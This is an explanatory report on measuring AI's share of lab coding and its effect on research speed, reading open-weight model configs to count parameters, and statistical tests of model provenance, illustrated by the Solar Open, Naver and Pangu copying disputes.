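The main sources for AI's share of a lab's code are the labs' own figures, and Anthropic has published the most. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, challenged an early claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Redwood estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code Anthropic merged. It accepted that the share might be near 90% if one also counted code such as scripts run once and discarded. Fortune (2026) reported in January that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI claimed AI was writing nearly all their code.

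Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later made the same distinction as Redwood. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged lines in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. According to a footnote, the leadership's figure of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% is probably a little low, because Anthropic cannot trace every line, and some of the untraced lines came from other automatic tools.

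LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported on Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Anthropic states in an amended version that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures are probably accurate as counts because they come from a securities filing, but accurate counts of code don't necessarily measure research well.

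The equivalent figure for the second quarter had been eight times. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, gives the earlier steps from Anthropic's chart, which makes it possible to compare three series:

| Measure | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex contributor-days of 24 hours or more | 1.0% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Navigara's score per engineer, relative to Q1 2025 | 1.2× | 2.1× | 2.4× |
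| Anthropic's merged lines per person, relative to the years before 2025 | 2.5× | 5.8× | 8× |

All three rise steeply at the start of 2026, which is good evidence that the way these companies write software changed around then. Better coding agents are the obvious candidate. The sizes of the increases are not comparable, since the table mixes hours, scores and lines.

The jump from eight to 45 in one quarter is much larger than any before it. Engineers may have handed far more work to agents that run unattended, but the two numbers may also measure different things. The earlier one covers merged lines per active contributor, while the filing refers to code contributed per engineer.

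### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. One reason is that people do more of whatever has become cheap. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests, at an hour each. AI then doubles the speed of writing pull requests. The engineer keeps dividing the day equally and now produces four documents and eight pull requests, where there used to be four of each. Someone who looked only at the repository would see output double. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it has risen by much less:

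√(4 × 8) / √(4 × 4) = 1.41

That is a gain of 41%. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that people take on only because AI has made it easy. Anthropic's staff do some similar work, such as building exploratory tools and clearing up old problems, though it can be valuable. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but that is a poor measure of its value if no one would ever have spent that long on it.

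The other reason is that writing code is only one stage of making software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted AI tools and compared them with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, lines of code rose to 17 times their previous level, commits to 2.8 times, and releases of finished software to only 1.3 times. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but people did not use new apps any more than before.

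This matters for reading Anthropic's figures because they count lines of code, the measure that grew by far the most in that study. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases, which AI has not sped up as much. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. Research has further stages, including choosing which experiments to run and waiting for them to finish. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported a figure from Anthropic that is meant to cover the whole job, and it is far below Claude's share of the code.

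Kwa tried to work out what eight times the code implies for a researcher's total output. The simplest version of the model treats output as a product of code and everything else, weighted by the share of time, β, that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor M and nothing else improves, total output rises by:

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. A more general model, which lets code be a better or worse substitute for other work, gives values between 2.75 and 2.91 for a wide range of assumptions. Kwa settled on about 2.5 after allowing for AI helping less with the most important code. If AI-written code is also 1.8 times as wordy as human code, as METR's 2025 experiment roughly suggested, the estimate falls to around two.

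The range is narrow partly by luck because, as Kwa points out, the substitution assumption makes almost no difference when M is near 7.4. Putting the filing's figure of 45 into the same formulas gives anything from 3.7 to 12, so we can infer less about research from it than from the smaller figure. The result also depends heavily on β. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable, but if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, U would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3.

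### The dispute over "4x"

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, cited a survey in which staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, but said AI had not come close to doubling the pace of the company's progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that nobody outside the company could tell what "4x" meant.

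Under Redwood's preferred definition, AI makes a company four times as productive if managers would be equally happy to have no AI but employees who did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. A weaker definition requires only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which can be true even if much of that work was not worth doing by hand. Hiring four times as many people would be less useful than making the existing ones four times faster. Redwood guessed a multiplier of about 1.55 under its stricter definition, and thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

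Anthropic has since given more detail from a March poll of 130 people on its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording was meant to exclude Cadillac tasks, but it cannot correct for people misjudging their own speed. In METR's first experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. Anthropic accepts that the true figure was probably somewhat lower than four.

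The two sides also disagree about how much faster staff would have to work for AI progress to double in speed. Anthropic's system card put the necessary gain at roughly ten times what it had observed, or about 40 if "4x" is the starting point. Redwood thinks that about 5.3 would be enough. In its model, research depends on both labour and the computing power available for experiments, and a third of AI progress comes simply from training on more computing power. If staff become U times faster and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by:

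(2/3) × U^0.55 + 1/3

| Estimate of how much faster staff work | U | Resulting speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's estimate from lines of code | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Median answer in Anthropic's poll | 4 | 1.8 |

Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, which give values from 1.3 to 2.1 in the last row. Better data on the staff would therefore settle only part of the disagreement. Redwood suggests that Anthropic publish the exact question it asked and how long people took to answer, or let an outside organisation interview employees who understand the different meanings of "productivity".

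## Reading a model's design from its config file

Outsiders can study an open-weight model itself as well as the code around it. The config file is the best place to start because it is so short. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, has about 65 GB of weights, but one version of its config in the official Hugging Face repository is 377 bytes. From a file like this, a reader can work out how many parameters the model has and how many it uses for each token.

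### What the fields mean

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer first runs attention over the earlier tokens and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can store many parameters while using only a small share of them for any one token.

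The table gives the main fields from the config files of gpt-oss-120b and V4-Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek V4, using copies hosted on Hugging Face.

| Field | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V4-Pro | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 61 | How many rounds of processing each token gets |
| Hidden size | 2,880 | 7,168 | How many numbers represent a token between layers |
| Attention heads | 64 | 128 | How many comparisons with earlier tokens run in parallel |
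| Key-value heads | 8 | 1 | How much the model must cache for each token |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 384, plus 1 always in use | How much the model can store |
| Experts picked per token | 4 | 6 | How much of that store each token uses |
| Expert width | 2,880 | 3,072 | The size of each expert |
| Vocabulary | 201,088 | 129,280 | How many different tokens the model can read and write |
| Context length | 131,072 | 1,048,576 | The longest text it can handle, in tokens |
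| Number format | 4-bit (MXFP4) | 8-bit (FP8) | How much memory each parameter takes |
| Library version | 4.55.0.dev0 | 4.57.1 | Which version of the Transformers library wrote the file |

Some fields are more informative in combination. In gpt-oss-120b, eight attention heads share each set of keys and values, so the cache that stores them is an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. The config also limits every second layer to a "sliding window" of the latest 128 tokens, so only 18 layers have to cache the whole text. Each of those layers stores 1,024 numbers per token, which at two bytes per number comes to about 4.8 GB per conversation at the full context length. Someone who has never run the model can therefore estimate how many users one GPU can serve.

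Other fields in the same file indicate how the model got its context length of 131,072 tokens. They give an original length of 4,096 tokens and a scaling factor of 32, and 4,096 × 32 = 131,072. OpenAI's engineers evidently trained the model on short texts first, then extended its position encoding to cover longer ones.

The library version is weak evidence about dates. The ending ".dev0" marks a version still in development, so somebody was preparing gpt-oss for the Transformers library before a finished release supported it. But the version only indicates the earliest date somebody could have written the file. It doesn't show when the model was trained, and anyone who modifies a model and saves it again may overwrite the version number.

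Other fields have no effect on a finished model. "initializer_range", for example, sets the spread of the random numbers that training starts from. It is 0.02 in both of these configs and in a config for the DeepSeek V3 design on Hugging Face. This is more likely a default that nobody had reason to change than a value OpenAI and DeepSeek both chose, so it is poor evidence about how either lab trains.

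### Counting the parameters of gpt-oss-120b

Almost all the parameters are in the experts. Each one consists of three matrices, because OpenAI uses a feed-forward design called SwiGLU. The expert width happens to equal the hidden size, so all three matrices measure 2,880 by 2,880:

3 × 2,880 × 2,880 = 24.9 million parameters per expert

24.9 million × 128 experts × 36 layers = 114.66 billion

The config doesn't list the number of matrices, so a reader has to infer the 3 from the code or the design's name. With two, the whole model would have only about 79 billion parameters, far fewer than the "120b" in its name implies.

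Attention also uses matrices. The 64 heads work with 64 numbers each, or 4,096 in all, and the eight key-value heads with 512. One matrix produces the queries and another combines the heads' results, while two smaller ones produce the keys and values:

(2 × 2,880 × 4,096 + 2 × 2,880 × 512) × 36 = 0.96 billion

The last large part is the embeddings. One table turns each token in the vocabulary into 2,880 numbers at the start, and another turns the final numbers into a score for every possible next token. A field called "tie_word_embeddings" is set to false, which means that the two tables are separate:

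2 × 201,088 × 2,880 = 1.16 billion

The active parameter count for gpt-oss-120b uses the 4 experts that the router picks for each token instead of all 128. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives official figures to compare with.

| Part | Total (billions) | Active (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 114.66 | 3.58 |
| Attention | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Input embeddings | 0.58 | Not counted |
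| Output embeddings | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Sum | 116.78 | 5.12 |
| Official figure | 116.83 | 5.13 |

The missing 0.05 billion consists of small parts such as the routers and the constants that each layer adds to its results. Including them brings the total to 116,829,156,672, the same number that NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 120B* reports from counting the weights directly.

The active parameter count depends partly on convention. OpenAI leaves out the input embeddings, presumably because the model only looks up one row of that table per token. A catalogue page from NVIDIA lists 5.7 billion active parameters, which exceeds OpenAI's figure by almost exactly the 0.58 billion in the input table. Anyone comparing active parameters across labs should first check whether each count includes the input embeddings.

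The same calculation for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and 32 experts, gives 20.9 billion total parameters and 3.6 billion active ones, matching the model card.

File sizes provide an independent check on the config. According to OpenAI, the experts' weights take 4.25 bits each. That makes about 61 GB, and the remaining parameters add a little over 4 GB at two bytes each. The seven weight files in the official repository total 65.2 GB. If a config is missing or looks doubtful, an analyst who knows the number format can estimate the parameter count from the file sizes.

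The arithmetic can also be used to catch errors in reporting. On launch day, Fortune (2025) wrote that the model card confirmed "12 active experts out of 64". With experts of this size, 64 per layer would give a model of about 59 billion parameters, with 12 billion active. Both numbers are far from the official ones. The model card lists 128 experts, with four active.

### The gpt-oss leak of August 2025

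Outsiders had the correct number of experts before OpenAI announced anything. On 1 August 2025, four days before the release, *Leak suggests OpenAI's open-source AI model release is imminent* (Daws, 2025) reported that model repositories had appeared on Hugging Face and then vanished. TAO Daily, which reposted the article, gives their names as "yofo-deepcurrent/gpt-oss-120b" and "yofo-wildflower/gpt-oss-20b". The account names, which come before the slash, don't suggest a link to OpenAI, but the accounts' members included OpenAI staff. This was better evidence of the models' origin than the label "gpt-oss", which anyone can give a model.

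Developers had saved screenshots and a config file for the larger model. The file listed 128 experts with four in use, a large vocabulary and sliding-window attention, all of which the release confirmed. The article's main prediction, that a release was imminent, was right, but its guess of "potentially within hours" was a few days too early.

The errors came when people made claims about things the file didn't cover. The reported config was only for the 120B model, but one commenter in a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage wrote that the 20B model was "dense", meaning that it had no separate experts. A later commenter corrected this with the official parameter counts, and the 20B model turned out to have the same kind of design as the larger one. Others in the discussion suspected that OpenAI had leaked the files on purpose. Even if it did, the numbers would still be trustworthy,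 because a model won't load with the wrong ones.

OpenAI then used the leak in its own publicity, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), which includes an example in which a user tells gpt-oss-120b that details about it have leaked and asks how many experts it has per layer. The model's first search finds nothing useful. After 27 more calls to its browsing tool, it reaches an article that describes 36 layers, 128 experts and 4 active experts, and it answers correctly. Because the model had to look the answer up, the example also shows why asking a model about its own design is a poor substitute for reading the config.

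### Where DeepSeek spent its added parameters

Comparing two configs from the same lab can show what the lab decided to change. DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, and V4-Pro followed in April 2026 with 1.6 trillion. Both have 61 layers, a hidden size of 7,168 and 128 attention heads, but their experts are very different.

| | V3 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer to choose from | 256 | 384 |
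| Expert width | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Layers with experts | 58 | 61 |
| Parameters in those experts | 654 billion | 1,547 billion |
| Official total | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Experts used per token, including the permanent one | 9 | 7 |
| Feed-forward parameters used per token | 24 billion | 28 billion |
| Attention parameters | 11 billion | 18 billion |
| Official active parameters | 37 billion | 49 billion |

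The expert totals come from the same formula as before. For V4-Pro:

3 × 7,168 × 3,072 × 384 × 61 = 1,547 billion

The experts therefore account for about 890 billion of the roughly 930 billion added parameters, and the rest is within the rounding of "1.6 trillion". *DeepSeek V4 Technical Details*, an unofficial guide built on the config files, attributes the growth to more and wider experts. Those two changes multiply the experts' parameters by 2.25, but the actual factor is 2.37. The guide omits that DeepSeek also gave experts to the first three layers, which in V3 had one ordinary feed-forward network each. *DeepSeek-V4* confirms this change, which added 76 billion parameters.

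Most of the 12 billion active parameters that V4-Pro added over V3 are in attention, where DeepSeek enlarged the matrices that produce the queries and combine the heads' results. The experts added less because V4-Pro routes each token to six of them, where V3 used eight, which cancels most of the increase in width. In each layer that has experts, their total width rose by 125%, but the width of the ones the router selects rose by only 12.5%. V4-Pro's feed-forward and attention parts alone come to 46 billion active parameters, so the total of about 35 billion given in some early articles can't be right.

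DeepSeek thus greatly increased how much the model can store while only modestly increasing the computation for each token. A natural guess is that the lab wanted a model that knows more facts, and its own tests are consistent with this. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, the base model's score rose from 28.3 for V3.2, which is the same size as V3, to 55.2 for V4-Pro. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, the score barely changed, from 87.6 to 87.5. V4-Pro was also trained on more than twice as much data as V3, which could explain the improvement instead. But size seems to have mattered a great deal, because the smaller V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored only 30.1 on SimpleQA Verified after training on nearly as much data as V4-Pro.

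This kind of comparison works only while the lab keeps the same basic design, and DeepSeek has since changed it. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram, the lookup memory that people had wrongly expected in V4. It uses 8 billion parameters for each prompt token and 16 billion for each token it generates, because most of the prompt can skip most of the computation in the upper 20 of its 40 layers. A single active-parameter count therefore can't describe the model, and the V3 formula would overestimate the compute needed to process a long document by about a factor of two.

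### Fields that are easy to misread

Config fields have short names and no explanations, so you can copy every value correctly and still get the design wrong. The unofficial V4 guide is careful and mostly accurate, but it contains some instructive mistakes.

V4's config has a list called "compress_ratios", which gives the number of tokens that each entry in a layer's compressed cache represents. V4-Pro's list alternates between 4 and 128 and ends with a 0, which the guide interprets as a final layer with full, uncompressed attention. However, the list has an even number of values and the model has 61 layers, so the last value probably belongs to a separate module that predicts one extra token ahead and has its own field in the config. V4-Flash's list starts with two zeros, which the guide also interprets as full attention, but according to DeepSeek's paper, those two layers attend only to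 a sliding window of 128 tokens.

The guide also treats scaling V4's context from 65,536 tokens to about a million as a substitute for training on million-token texts. DeepSeek did train at that length, after stages at 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. The config contains the scaling factor but not the training schedule, which the guide seems to have inferred from the factor.

A config file can be incomplete even about the number format. The relevant block in V4-Pro's config lists only 8-bit numbers, but the experts use 4-bit ones, according to DeepSeek's paper. The experts hold about 97% of the parameters, so anyone who relied on that block would estimate nearly twice the memory the weights need. The guide gets this detail right because its author checked the paper.

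### What a config leaves out

Labs can safely publish configs partly because competitors learn little from them that would help train a better model. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Fortune that companies releasing open weights want to be useful to the public without putting their business at risk, and that Meta and Mistral had also left out proprietary information.

A config has no field for the training data or its token count. Training changes the values of the parameters but not how many there are, so the file is the same after a day of training as after three months. In its model card, OpenAI describes the data only as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. DeepSeek gives a figure of 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro. Without a token count, an analyst can't turn a parameter count into an estimate of training compute.

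A guess at training time from a model's config could be far off, as the two gpt-oss models show. The larger one took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours to train and the smaller one almost ten times less, even though the smaller one uses about 70% as many parameters per token. The training times should have been fairly similar if OpenAI had trained both on the same number of tokens. OpenAI probably trained the smaller model on far fewer, but neither config indicates this.

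The config file also doesn't show reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting scores for its attempts. OpenAI used methods similar to those behind its o3 model to teach gpt-oss to reason. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained one final model to imitate them all. These steps can greatly change what a model can do, but they don't change its dimensions.

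Failed and abandoned runs usually leave no trace in the config either. DeepSeek's paper describes sudden jumps in V4's training error, which forced the team to go back to earlier saved versions. One trace of this in the config is the field "swiglu_limit", set to 10, which caps extreme values inside the experts. DeepSeek found that the cap made training more stable. The gpt-oss-120b config has the same field, set to 7, and DeepSeek cites a 2025 OpenAI publication for the technique. A reader with only the two configs might have suspected the instability and the borrowing, but would have needed the paper to confirm them.

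A larger model size in the config also does not mean the model is better. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash roughly matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters, and attributes this partly to better training data.

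## Finding out what a model was built from

A config file gives a model's shape but not the origin of its weights. Many developers on a model hub start from somebody else's open-weight model, called the parent, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Some also quantize it, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a machine with less memory, or merge the weights of several models into one.

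The identity of the parent model matters to customers who must obey its licence and to governments that have paid for a domestic model. It also matters for judging a lab, since fine-tuning a strong model takes far less money and skill than training one from scratch.

### What developers declare

Some developers name the model they built on. On Hugging Face, the card for KETI-AIR's *HyperCLOVA X KETI-HAECHI-32B* gives its origin as a model from Naver, a South Korean internet company. Anyone tracing the links back would stop there, although part of Naver's model came from Alibaba in China and so, presumably, did part of KETI-AIR's. Country-of-origin labels can also hide dependencies further up the chain, according to Cisco research reported in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026).

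*Economies of Open Intelligence* followed parent links in a dataset of 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on Hugging Face. These models account for 97.6% of downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. For some analyses, the researchers credited each model's downloads to its earliest known ancestor, which they found by following the links back until they reached a model with no listed parent. Where a model listed several parents, they used only the first. A developer who lists no parent is therefore credited with downloads that would otherwise go to the ancestor's developer.

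The hub's own records were too incomplete for much of this work. Only 23.6% of models had usable size data, so the researchers estimated most of the rest from file sizes. They also paid trained annotators to look up details of 2,875 popular models, including what each one was adapted from. In that group, models with disclosed and available training data received 79% of downloads up to 2022 but only about 40% in 2025. The data excludes models that their owners had deleted or made private before the researchers collected it.

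A model's files sometimes reveal which model it was built from, even when nobody meant to document it. The config of a small chatbot called rockchatbot contains the line "_name_or_path": "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", which records the model its developer loaded and then adapted. But the software doesn't need this line to run the model, so anyone can delete it.

Version histories are of limited use. In *Studying, Identifying, and Fixing Hidden Technical Debt in AI-Intensive Cyber-Physical Systems*, Beena (2026) found a GitHub repository with the development work for under 15% of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. The models' cards typically got only minor updates. The 15% figure comes from a short overview of a doctoral project, which gives no sample size. If it is roughly right, outsiders can see the finished files of most popular models but not the work that led to them.

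### Predicting what the card leaves out

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the licence and adaptation-method fields were blank in the records studied. SemFin, the paper's method for filling these gaps, uses only the names of the fields in a config file, not their values. Adapted models often lose fields for general text-generation settings, such as "temperature", and gain fields for their new purpose. A quantized model, for instance, needs fields that describe its number format.

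SemFin combines these names with the tags on the model's page, gives more weight to rarer terms, and feeds the result to a classifier built from decision trees. Each kind of missing information has its own classifier. The researchers removed terms that would have given the answer away, such as "finetune". They then trained the classifiers on part of the data and checked the predictions on the rest:

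| Missing information | Correct predictions | Average accuracy across labels |
|---|---|---|
| Software library | 98.9% | 78.5% |
| Model type | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| Task | 93.4% | 77.9% |
| Method of adaptation | 91.4% | 66.7% |
| Licence | 78.6% | 57.3% |

The scores in the last column give rare labels the same weight as common ones, and they show that SemFin is much worse at recognising unusual methods and licences. Licences are the hardest to predict, probably because a developer can choose one without changing the software.

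These figures may be too optimistic for poorly documented models, where the method is most needed. Ajibode and colleagues dropped the half of their initial list that had no task tag. They also took the labels for adaptation methods from keywords in names, tags and cards, so the classifier learned from models whose developers had left some description. The initial list may also be incomplete. It has 1,048,575 models, one less than the maximum number of rows in an Excel worksheet, which suggests that a spreadsheet cut it off.

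With the predicted labels added, the researchers could trace 131,788 chains of adaptation instead of 31,795, more than four times as many. The 75.9% expansion reported in the abstract is the share of the final total that was new. The proportion of licence patterns with a conflict, such as a non-commercial parent with a commercial child, rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%.

However, SemFin predicts how a developer adapted a model, not which model the developer started from. If the model card conceals the parent model, someone has to compare the models themselves to identify it.

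### How a provenance test works

A provenance test is a statistical comparison used to judge whether one model descends from another. The analyst has to choose which tensors (blocks of numbers, such as a weight matrix in one layer) to compare. The large attention and feed-forward matrices are good evidence because they start out random, so two labs that train separately will end up with millions of values that don't line up, even if their models give similar answers.

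The analyst also needs a measure of similarity. Cosine similarity treats two tensors, a and b, as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = Σ a(i) b(i) / √(Σ a(i)² · Σ b(i)²)

Pearson correlation, r, is cosine similarity calculated after subtracting each tensor's average from its values. It measures whether the two tensors rise above and fall below their averages in the same places. Both measures equal 1 for a perfect match.

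A similarity score between two models means little without knowing what unrelated models score by chance. There may be few unrelated models with the right shape to measure, so *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) creates artificial comparisons by shuffling the units inside a model's feed-forward network. These units have no natural order. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged, and training could just as easily have produced the swapped version. If two labs trained their models independently, unit 5 in one doesn't especially resemble unit 5 in the other, so shuffling one model's units should make no systematic difference to the similarity. But a fine-tuned model inherits the order of its parent's units, so shuffling them destroys the match.

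The p-value comes from counting how many shuffled copies are at least as similar as the original:

p = (1 + copies at least as similar) / (1 + all copies)

If none of 999 copies is as similar as the original, p is 1/1,000. Independent models would produce a result this extreme at most once in a thousand tests.

Before running the test, the analyst should choose a significance level, which is the rate of false accusations to accept. The usual 5% is far too lenient for a search through many models. The researchers tried their test on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. These make 210 pairs, of which 69 were related. At the 5% level, the other 141 pairs would produce about seven false accusations. A simple correction divides the level by the number of pairs:

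0.05 / 210 = 0.00024

Reaching a p-value that low by shuffling takes at least 4,199 copies. *Independence Tests for Language Models* reports extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French lab Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

Ordinary fine-tuning weakens the signal only slightly. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* compared one set of weights in GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning had changed up to 96% of these weights in the early layers but only about 0.1% in the deep ones. The changes were tiny, averaging about 0.0005 even in the first layer, and the correlation between the two models' weights stayed close to 1 throughout. Continued training on a large new body of text weakens the signal more and erases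 some fingerprints that survive fine-tuning.

A developer who wants to hide a model's parent can also shuffle the units. The basic shuffling test does not work after such shuffling or a change of architecture. Other tests undo the shuffling by finding the best match between two models' units before comparing them.

Even a tiny p-value doesn't show which model came first. Model A may descend from B, B from A, or both from a third model. Release dates usually help, but a lab may have trained a model long before releasing it.

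### Why Solar Open looked like a copy

A dispute in South Korea shows the risk of skipping the comparison with unrelated models. The government was running a competition to develop domestic AI models, which teams had to build from scratch. The start-up Upstage presented its entry, Solar Open 100B, on 30 December 2025. On 1 January, Sionic AI's chief executive, Ko Seokhyeon, publicly claimed that it was derived from GLM-4.5-Air.

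The main evidence was that Solar's LayerNorm weights looked nearly identical to GLM's. Sionic AI found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between them. These weights are the multipliers that every layer uses to rescale the 4,096 numbers representing a token before passing those numbers to attention and to the feed-forward network.

But these multipliers all start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so two lists of them point in roughly the same direction whatever their details. Write v for a list's standard deviation divided by its average, which measures how much its values vary. Then:

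cos(a, b) = (1 + r · v(a) · v(b)) / √((1 + v(a)²)(1 + v(b)²))

Suppose two lists are uncorrelated (r = 0) and the values in each typically vary by 10%. Their cosine is then 1/1.01, or 0.99, and comes entirely from the shared average.

Sionic AI later repeated the analysis with Pearson correlation and added two comparisons missing from the original accusation, one between a known parent model and its child and one with an unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. For each pair, the table shows the layer with the highest cosine similarity.

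| Pair | Relationship | Cosine | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and child | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar and GLM | In dispute | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Two unrelated lists of 4,096 values typically have a Pearson correlation about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, away from zero by chance. The correlation of 0.02 between Solar and GLM is therefore what one would expect from unrelated models. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for layers in different positions. Copying should have produced a clearly larger gap.

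Upstage had replied within a day. Its chief executive, Kim Sunghoon, argued that cosine similarity was the wrong measure and that Pearson correlation showed no match, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Kim likened the accusation to opening two English dictionaries and pointing out that their contents are similar. The LayerNorm weights in question made up only about 0.0004% of the model.

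So few weights can't prove that a model is original either, as Sionic AI concedes in its second analysis. Upstage's better evidence was its complete training record, which it disclosed at a public session streamed on YouTube. A model that starts from random weights makes almost random predictions at first, whereas a fine-tuned one starts with the abilities of the model it was built from, so their training records look quite different from the start. Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before checking further, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

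Ko had also alleged that Upstage reused most of GLM's training code. Upstage answered that labs like GLM's developer don't publish their training code, so there was nothing to reuse. Upstage did use parts of Hugging Face's public code in the software for running Solar Open. According to Digital Today, Upstage said that the licence allowed this and that it had since corrected the wording that cited the licence. Evidence that a lab reused code is only weak evidence that it reused weights, and the same is true in reverse.

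### Naver's borrowed vision encoder

In the same competition, a similar accusation against Naver turned out to be true. Naver's entry processed images with a vision encoder, a component that converts a picture into numbers the language model can use. *Will Naver's Sovereign Model Address the Technological Sovereignty Controversy?* (Lee, 2026) reported an analysis from the developer community that compared this encoder with the one in Alibaba's Qwen. The cosine similarity was 99.51%, much like Solar's, but the Pearson correlation was 98.98%, which separate training could not realistically produce.

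Naver acknowledged using Qwen's encoder. In The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, the company compared the encoder to an optic nerve and the language model to the brain. It said it had chosen a proven component for stability and could replace it with its own. Critics replied that the encoder also determines which parts of an image are important and reportedly held about 12% of the parameters.

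By then the dispute was about the rule rather than the facts. The science ministry said in early January that it had no specific criteria for "from scratch". On 15 January it announced that a team must at least initialise the weights itself before training. It eliminated Naver and advanced Upstage to the next round, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project*. Clarifying the standard while applying it seems hard on Naver, although the original call had asked for domestic development "from design to pre-training". In June, Naver announced its own encoder in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

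The case also shows why an analyst should test a model part by part. If only one component is borrowed and most of the model is original, a single correlation over all the weights could be so low that the analyst misses the borrowing.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

An earlier accusation is harder to judge. On 4 July 2025, an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub about Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reported that the paper claimed an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Pangu is much larger, with 72 billion parameters, and is a mixture of experts, whereas Qwen 2.5 14B has a single feed-forward network in each layer. A developer can turn a model like Qwen into a mixture of experts by copying each feed-forward network several times and training the copies to specialise.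 The attention weights could then carry over more or less directly, so they are a sensible place to look for signs of copying.

The paper gave a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention parameters. This is weaker evidence than the figures for Naver, because it compares summaries of the weights, such as how widely they spread in each layer, rather than the individual weights. The summaries reduce billions of numbers to a few dozen. Pearson correlation removes a shared average but not a shared trend, so if the spread of the weights tends to rise with depth in most models, the summaries of unrelated models will also be highly correlated.

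Sionic AI's data on Solar and GLM shows that such trends exist, at least for LayerNorm weights. In both models, the overall size of one set of these weights grows several-fold from the early layers to the late ones, although the individual values are uncorrelated between the models. An analyst who compared only the sizes, layer by layer, could easily have concluded that Solar was a copy. Interpreting Pangu's 0.927 requires knowing how often unrelated models of similar depth score as high.

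The paper's other evidence was a line in Huawei's published code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", which zhangxinyue (2025) quoted. This shows that some of the code came from Alibaba's project. The linking assumption that copied code implies copied weights is a poor one, because engineers often adapt public code for a model they train themselves.

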